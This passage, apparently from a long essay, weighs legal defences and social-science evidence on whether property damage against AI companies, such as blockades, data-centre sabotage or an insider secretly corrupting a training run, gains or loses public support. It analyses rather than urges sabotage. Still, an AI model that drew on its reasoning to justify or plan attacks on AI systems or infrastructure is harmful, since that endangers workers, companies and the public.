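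A federal appeals court went further in *United States v. Schoon* (1991). The defendants had disrupted a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest American aid to El Salvador. The court ruled out the necessity defence for all indirect civil disobedience, in which protesters break one law to oppose another law or policy. It reasoned that a lawful policy is not a harm that courts can recognise, that such protests are unlikely to end the policy by themselves, and that people can always petition Congress. The last point is rather too confident, since Congress may not act in time in an emergency. But the court was right to worry that juries would in effect decide foreign policy if they could excuse any protester whose cause they shared.

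In English law, the Criminal Damage Act excuses people who honestly believed that the owner, knowing the circumstances, would have consented to the damage. Climate protesters argued that the owners of buildings they had damaged would have consented if they had understood climate change. In 2024 the Court of Appeal held that "the circumstances" are those of the damage itself, not the merits of the protesters' cause.

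Some courts are more open to the defence. Ken Ward, one of the Valve Turners, won a new trial in 2019 when an appeal court in Washington state held that the jury should have heard his necessity defence. He had evidence that years of lawful climate campaigning had achieved little.

To claim necessity under California law, Stop AI's members would have to show that they blocked OpenAI's doors in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative and reasonably believed that the blockade was needed to prevent significant harm. Each condition would be hard to meet because experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, campaigners can lobby legislators, and blocking a door for an afternoon doesn't stop a company from training models. Someone who destroyed a model could argue more strongly that they prevented harm, but would have to justify far more damage.

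The defence fits much better if an engineer damages an AI system to stop it attacking a hospital's computers.

### What legal labels can settle

People have some moral reason to obey a law that voters can change, even if they think it is mistaken. Gandhi's warning about everybody claiming a right to destroy things gives Marta, Neil and Joan another reason to obey the law, whether or not their acts were violent, though that reason isn't always decisive.

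The labels are much less useful for telling the three apart. Marta's deletion harms her company as much in London as in San Francisco, although only American law calls it damage. A legislator may have good reasons to define violence broadly for controlling riots and narrowly for sentencing repeat offenders, but neither definition is meant to answer a philosophical question.

"Terrorism" is the most misleading of these labels, because most people take it to mean killing or terrifying civilians. Britain's legal definition can apply to someone who endangers nobody, so a "terrorist connection" does not necessarily mean that anyone was at risk. Jonathan Hall, the official who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, has called the clause on property damage "clearly very wide".

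Courts' findings of fact are a better guide. Johnson found that the Filton four had been reckless about the safety of guards and that three of them had confronted a guard with sledgehammers or a lit flare. These facts count heavily against them under Marcou's safeguarding test and Malm's rules, regardless of the Terrorism Act's definition. If they had smashed the same drones in an empty building and waited for the police, the damage might still have met that definition, but the case against them would have rested on the damage and the pressure it was meant to exert.

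A verdict can't settle the moral question either. By the usual estimates, the Seeds of Hope women did at least as much damage as the Filton four, and the jury acquitted the women without giving reasons.

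## Does property damage gain or lose public support?

Malm told saboteurs to stop if they were hurting their movement, which assumes that someone can tell whether they are. Social scientists have tried to find out, mostly by studying riots, revolutions and, more recently, climate protests.

"Public support" can mean support for a group, for its moderate allies or for its cause, and property damage may affect each differently. After a raid on a data centre, a voter might despise the raiders, feel warmer towards a law-abiding group such as PauseAI, and want the same AI laws as before. Researchers have found fairly consistently that groups lose support when they damage property, but they disagree about the effect on moderate allies and on the cause. Many of the studies also mix broken windows with thrown stones, or with blocked roads where nothing was broken, so it is hard to tell how much of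 the reaction was to the damage.

### How a radical flank can help or hurt

Psychologists have an explanation for why the radical flank effect can either help or hurt a moderate group. People may contrast the group with the radicals, so that protesters holding placards seem more reasonable after someone else has smashed a machine, or they may lump the two together and partly blame the protesters for the damage.

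Which of these happens probably depends on how easily people can tell the groups apart. Moderates therefore have a reason to condemn the radicals loudly, as Malm wants them to, and a movement's opponents have a reason to say they are all one group.

Radicals might also help by frightening a government into making concessions to the moderates, as Malm thinks happened in 1963. This could work even if the public disliked everyone involved, so surveys of public opinion can't test this part of Malm's argument.

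A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radicals can help or hurt the moderates in their movement. According to a summary in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, harm is more likely when the radicals use violence. Radicals don't need to be popular to help the moderates, but people must see their concerns as understandable and their actions as within moral limits. The review gives violence against people as an example of crossing those limits. Whether property damage also crosses them may vary by country. Hendrik Meyer, a Hamburg researcher, suggests that in Germany even blocking cars may have seemed morally wrong.

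### What experiments have found

In a typical experiment, researchers give people slightly different descriptions of a protest and compare their reactions. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six such experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. More extreme actions, such as vandalising property and blocking highways, reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its central cause in five. People's existing politics made little difference to their reactions. But the researchers defined extreme actions as harmful, highly disruptive or both, so their overall result covers much more than property damage.

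Two of the same researchers later studied how radical groups affect support for moderate ones. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), 2,772 people read about two groups in the same movement. The first group was described as peaceful to some participants and radical to others. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was peaceful.

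In one animal rights experiment, the radical group blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Average support for it was 2.99, compared with 3.94 for a peaceful version of the same group. Support for a separate, moderate group was slightly higher among people who had read about the radicals (5.25) than among those who had not (5.01). The radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained.

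In the climate experiment, the radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars, so it tested violence against both property and people. Support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Support for climate policies did not change noticeably.

Simpson and colleagues also found that the radicals' tactics produced the effect, while their demands made little difference. If the same is true of AI activism, Stop AI's blockades do more than its call for a permanent ban to make PauseAI look moderate.

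These gains may be overstated. As the researchers acknowledge, people read about the second group minutes after the first, which makes a contrast easy to notice. In real life, someone might hear about the moderates months after the sabotage and remember only that people who worry about AI damage property.

Other experimenters have found less consistent effects. *The Radical Flank* reports two experiments, with 485 and 455 participants, that used invented newspaper articles about protests over a British university's catering and about fracking in America. Adding a violent wing to a peaceful movement raised support for the moderates in the first experiment, but in the second it only lowered support for the radicals.

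*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies* reports the experiment closest to the question of property damage. Researchers showed a representative sample of 8,001 people in France either no protest or one in which protesters marched peacefully, occupied an office, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the group, willingness to join the movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These losses grew as the actions became more extreme. Support for a more moderate climate group did not rise.

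Some smaller studies conflict with the finding that support for climate policy fell. Nylund and his colleagues asked 178 Australian students and 511 British adults about protesters who either held a rally or blockaded property and spray-painted it. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), the blockade and spray-painting alienated people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that these tactics weakened support for the wider movement or for climate action. Philippe Joly, at the Free University of Berlin, got much the same result in a 2025 experiment on mass obstruction without planned damage.

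The size of the studies may explain part of the conflict. A comparison of two groups of *n* people has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations. That is about 0.25 for the British study, if its 511 people were split in two and each judged one protest, and about 0.10 for five groups of 1,600, roughly the French design. So the British study could easily have missed a fall in support as small as the gain that Simpson and colleagues found for the moderates. The French result deserves more weight, and it suggests that damaging property reduces support for a cause, though perhaps not by much.

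People may also react to the idea of damage more than to the loss. *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests* reports that support for protests was no different whether the question mentioned "damaging pieces of art" or only pretending to damage them. Protesters may therefore not win sympathy by being careful. Marta, for example, might get little credit for making sure that another copy survived when she deleted a checkpoint.

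### Just Stop Oil and Last Generation

Experiments mostly use invented groups and measure people's first impressions of them. Field studies follow real groups, which the public has often heard about many times, but researchers can't control what else happens.

In November 2022 Just Stop Oil spent a week stopping traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after, and Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the study in 2024. The share who said they supported Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to have warmed to Friends of the Earth.

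This is the best-known evidence of a positive radical flank effect in a real campaign, but the protesters didn't set out to damage anything or hurt anyone. The effect also looks small. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness was associated with a 0.09-point rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02, a third of the total 0.06-point rise in support. The rest presumably had other causes, including a UN climate summit that began the same week.

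Awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked to slightly lower support for climate policy, though the link was weak enough to be due to chance. There was also some sign that support rose among people who already identified with moderate groups and fell among others.

Just Stop Oil itself stayed unpopular, with only 16 per cent of the British public viewing it favourably, according to Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*. They found no sign that it had turned people against action on climate change, which 82 per cent still considered an important issue. The group also failed to get across its demand for an end to new oil and gas licences. In a small survey of 250 people, 83 per cent had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted.

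Just Stop Oil's message mostly failed to reach the public, even though the group had a simple demand, spokespeople and three years of publicity. Newspapers were partly responsible. In April 2022 most articles about the group quoted its activists, but by June 2023 the proportion had roughly halved, and reporters increasingly quoted politicians and annoyed members of the public. This failure matters for Marcou's communication test, which asks whether damage expresses a political message.

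The flank effect may also be brief. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes in German news media* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,376 articles and 225,121 readers' comments about the German groups Last Generation, which blocked roads and committed vandalism, and Fridays for Future, which held authorised marches. In the weeks after Last Generation received more coverage, news articles and commenters on left-leaning sites became more favourable to Fridays for Future, but commenters on right-leaning sites became more hostile.

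Over longer periods these gains disappeared, and commenters on left-leaning sites became somewhat less favourable than Mayrhofer and colleagues would otherwise have expected. People who comment on news sites are an unusual sample, but a similar split in the wider public would be a problem for AI campaigners, who currently have allies on both sides.

### Ecotage and the Green vote

None of these groups did much planned damage. *How Radical Environmental Sabotage Impacts US Elections* (Farrer and Klein, 2019) studies groups that did. It covers 154 incidents between 1984 and 2012, mostly large-scale arson and mostly by the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front. The activists typically worked in small cells and nobody was physically harmed, so this is a rare study of planned, secretive attacks on property alone.

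Farrer and Klein compared the Green Party's vote share in congressional districts where such an attack had happened in the previous two years with its share elsewhere. They expected voters to punish the Greens for sabotage the party had nothing to do with, unless the saboteurs had the excuse that environmentalists had tried elections and kept losing.

The results fit this idea. In a district where the Greens had won every state-level race they had recently entered, a single attack was associated with a large fall in their vote. In districts where they had lost every such race, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Neither Republicans nor Democrats gained or lost votes.

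But the main result rests on only 85 elections. The estimated loss in the first kind of district is 4.3 percentage points, although no Green candidate in that sample won more than 4.11 per cent. For a typical district, the model predicts a vote of minus 2.69 per cent. Farrer and Klein correctly explain this as a side effect of fitting a straight line to numbers close to zero, but the size of the loss is still unknown. They also can't rule out that the districts differed in other ways.

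Their idea about excuses is still worth taking seriously because it matches a common intuition about last resorts. It also helps explain why Stop AI and PauseAI would suffer if a saboteur struck now, when few voters would believe that peaceful options have run out.

### Riots and votes

Studies of riots are better known, but they concern violence against people as well as property. Omar Wasow examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in counties near peaceful protests. Newspapers reported those protests largely in terms of civil rights, especially when police or white mobs attacked the marchers, and reported violent protests in terms of crime and disorder.

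Wasow then estimated how the riots after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968 affected that November's election. He compared places where it rained at the time with places that stayed dry, because places that had riots differed in many other ways from places that didn't. People are less likely to riot in the rain, and rain in a particular week has no obvious connection to how a county votes seven months later. The comparison is therefore close to one in which chance decided where riots happened.

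Wasow estimated that the riots moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of the white vote towards the Republicans. Richard Nixon won the national vote by less than one percentage point, so Wasow concluded that the riots probably tipped the election.

That range is wide. The riots involved dozens of deaths as well as extensive arson and looting, so nobody can separate voters' reaction to burned shops from their reaction to the deaths. *Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention*, based on interviews with Black Lives Matter activists, shows that some protesters think riots damage the movement's image but accept this because they believe the press would otherwise ignore them. Wasow found that peaceful marches also made the news when the authorities overreacted, which partly answers their concern.

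In May 2016, police in Barcelona evicted squatters from a former bank, and several nights of rioting followed, in which people fought the police, burned rubbish containers and smashed bank windows. A survey happened to be under way, so Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza could compare people interviewed before the riots with people interviewed after them. Support for the 15-M, Spain's movement against austerity, was about 12 percentage points lower in the second group.

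The riots reduced support for the movement even though it had not organised them, so this is a negative flank effect outside the laboratory. Committed supporters hardly changed their minds, and most of the loss came from everyone else. The violence was against both people and property.

Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found the opposite effect after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. The riot began after a jury acquitted the police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. More than fifty people died, and property damage came to roughly a billion dollars. The researchers compared local votes on education spending before the riot and a few weeks after it. Support for spending on public schools rose, apparently because the riot led more Black and white residents with liberal views to register and vote. Many of them were still voting more than a decade later.

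The studies of 1968 and 1992 can both be right, because Wasow measured how white voters across the country reacted, while Enos and his colleagues looked at a single, mostly liberal area. A riot can drive away distant voters and still mobilise people who share the rioters' anger. In Los Angeles, people were angry about a beating that millions had watched on television, and nothing equivalent has happened with AI so far.

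### Campaigns against governments

In a study that Malm disputes, Chenoweth and Stephan compared how often campaigns succeeded, not how they affected public opinion. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. The difference is large, but we can infer little from it about sabotage because of how they sorted the campaigns.

Chenoweth and Stephan count destroying infrastructure as a violent tactic, along with bombing and shooting, so they agree with the strict view about single acts. But they gave each campaign one label according to its main method, which is why Malm could find so much stone-throwing in the campaigns they labelled nonviolent. The campaigns they labelled violent are mostly armed insurgencies. They therefore compared mass movements with guerrilla wars, not peaceful campaigns with similar ones whose members also broke machines.

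In 2018, Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley proposed a middle category, "unarmed collective violence", which includes stone-throwing, arson and petrol bombs. They found that riots were associated with political liberalisation across 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004. Anisin's finer sorting of the campaigns, which favoured mixed methods, uses their category. The category is an improvement, but it still groups burning a police station with injuring a policeman.

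Martin and colleagues report Chenoweth's reply to some of this criticism. Chenoweth accepts that unarmed violence has more ambiguous effects than armed violence, but defends calling a campaign "primarily nonviolent" when its leaders and nearly all participants deliberately keep to nonviolence, and treats the exceptions as a violent flank. That seems a reasonable way to describe a movement, but it doesn't show whether the flank helped.

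Chenoweth and Stephan argue that peaceful movements often win when soldiers and police refuse to defend the government, and this part of their explanation may apply to AI. The nearest equivalent is the engineers, who can refuse to work on a project or warn the public, as several did in 2026. Engineers are probably less likely to do either if a saboteur among their colleagues has deceived them.

### Who breaks it, and whose it is

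People's reactions to damage also depend on whether they like the person who did it. Just Stop Oil mostly caused delays, but the *Daily Mail* called its members "eco-zealots" in 792 of its 2,506 articles about them. During the same period, other protesters destroyed public property by sawing down the cameras that enforce London's charge on polluting cars. Berglund and colleagues note that the newspaper called these protesters activists or vigilantes, and quoted members of the public who thought they were heroes.

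The American public seems to judge in a similar way to the newspaper. Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham, writing in the forum on Malm, describes a 2023 study in which the strongest influence on people's support for a tactic was whether they shared the activists' politics. *The influence of Political trust on the acceptance of Violence* (2025) reports that people who trust institutions less are more willing to accept violent tactics by protesters.

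Even so, public sympathy for property damage is limited. In a national survey by PRRI (2026), an American polling organisation, only 7 per cent of people said their own political allies would be justified in damaging or destroying property as a form of protest. More people, 12 per cent, would justify imprisoning a dangerous political opponent without trial.

### Opinion on AI

Pollsters don't seem to have asked whether people approve of attacks on AI companies or data centres. According to The Week's *AI*, many people on social media justified the attacks on Sam Altman's home, but people who post about such attacks are probably far from typical, so PRRI's figure is a better guide to public opinion.

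The public already agrees with many of the critics' aims. In a poll reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), 49 per cent supported a moratorium on new data centres and 16 per cent opposed one. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of Americans opposed having one built near them, up 12 points in four months. About 68 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

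These figures could encourage a saboteur, since many people would at least understand the choice of target. But a movement with this much public support also has more to lose from a backlash than an unpopular one. That support doesn't necessarily come from concern about the dangers that worry PauseAI, since many people oppose data centres for local reasons.

Peaceful campaigns against data centres are also winning. Engelfried (2026), in *The data center backlash that's uniting America*, reports that local opposition stalled or defeated more than $150 billion worth of projects in 2025. Seattle adopted a moratorium, and in June 2026 New York's legislature passed a statewide one, which still needed the governor's signature. If Farrer and Klein are right, voters would be least forgiving of sabotage when peaceful campaigns are succeeding, because the saboteurs couldn't say that ordinary politics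 had failed. Someone worried about superintelligence could correctly reply that a moratorium on data centres in Seattle does nothing to stop training runs elsewhere, but that would be hard to explain to voters just after an attack.

The positive flank effect may be weaker for AI than for climate change. Social Change Lab suspects that the effect works best in large movements, where people can easily tell radicals from moderates. Nearly everyone in Britain has heard of Friends of the Earth, whereas many people would first hear of PauseAI in a news report about a crime that someone else committed. Reporters' questions to PauseAI and Stop AI after the attack on Altman's home look more like the start of lumping these groups in with the attacker than of contrasting them with him.

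The French experiment gives little reason to think that damaging a company's computers would annoy people less than blocking a motorway, even though it wouldn't delay commuters. People objected more as the actions became more extreme, and the researchers treated damaging infrastructure as more extreme than blocking public transport. But respondents may have imagined damage to something they use themselves, and nobody has tested how they would feel about damage to a half-trained model.

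### Damage the public never hears of

Almost all of this research assumes that people know about the act. The Earth Liberation Front worked in secret but claimed many of its fires. Neil quietly corrupts a training run and doesn't claim it, so if he succeeds, there is no public reaction to measure. He can't produce a positive flank effect either, because people can't compare a moderate group with saboteurs they don't know exist.

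Secrecy therefore only postpones the question of public support. If investigators find out what Neil did, the public will probably first hear about it from his employer or a prosecutor. People will learn about the damage and the months of lying at the same time, and perhaps also about customers who relied on the faulty model. Just Stop Oil lost control of its story even though its members were giving interviews. Neil would start from a much worse position, and any moderate group he had ever belonged to would have to answer for what he did.

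Marta would have her statement ready, so the public would know within a day who she was and what she wanted. The experiments still suggest she would lose support for herself and probably gain little for her cause, but no researcher has tested a protest like hers. The studies concern crowds, road-blockers and arsonists, all of them outsiders. An employee who destroys her own work and gives her name might seem more like a whistleblower than a vandal, especially if her colleagues backed her.
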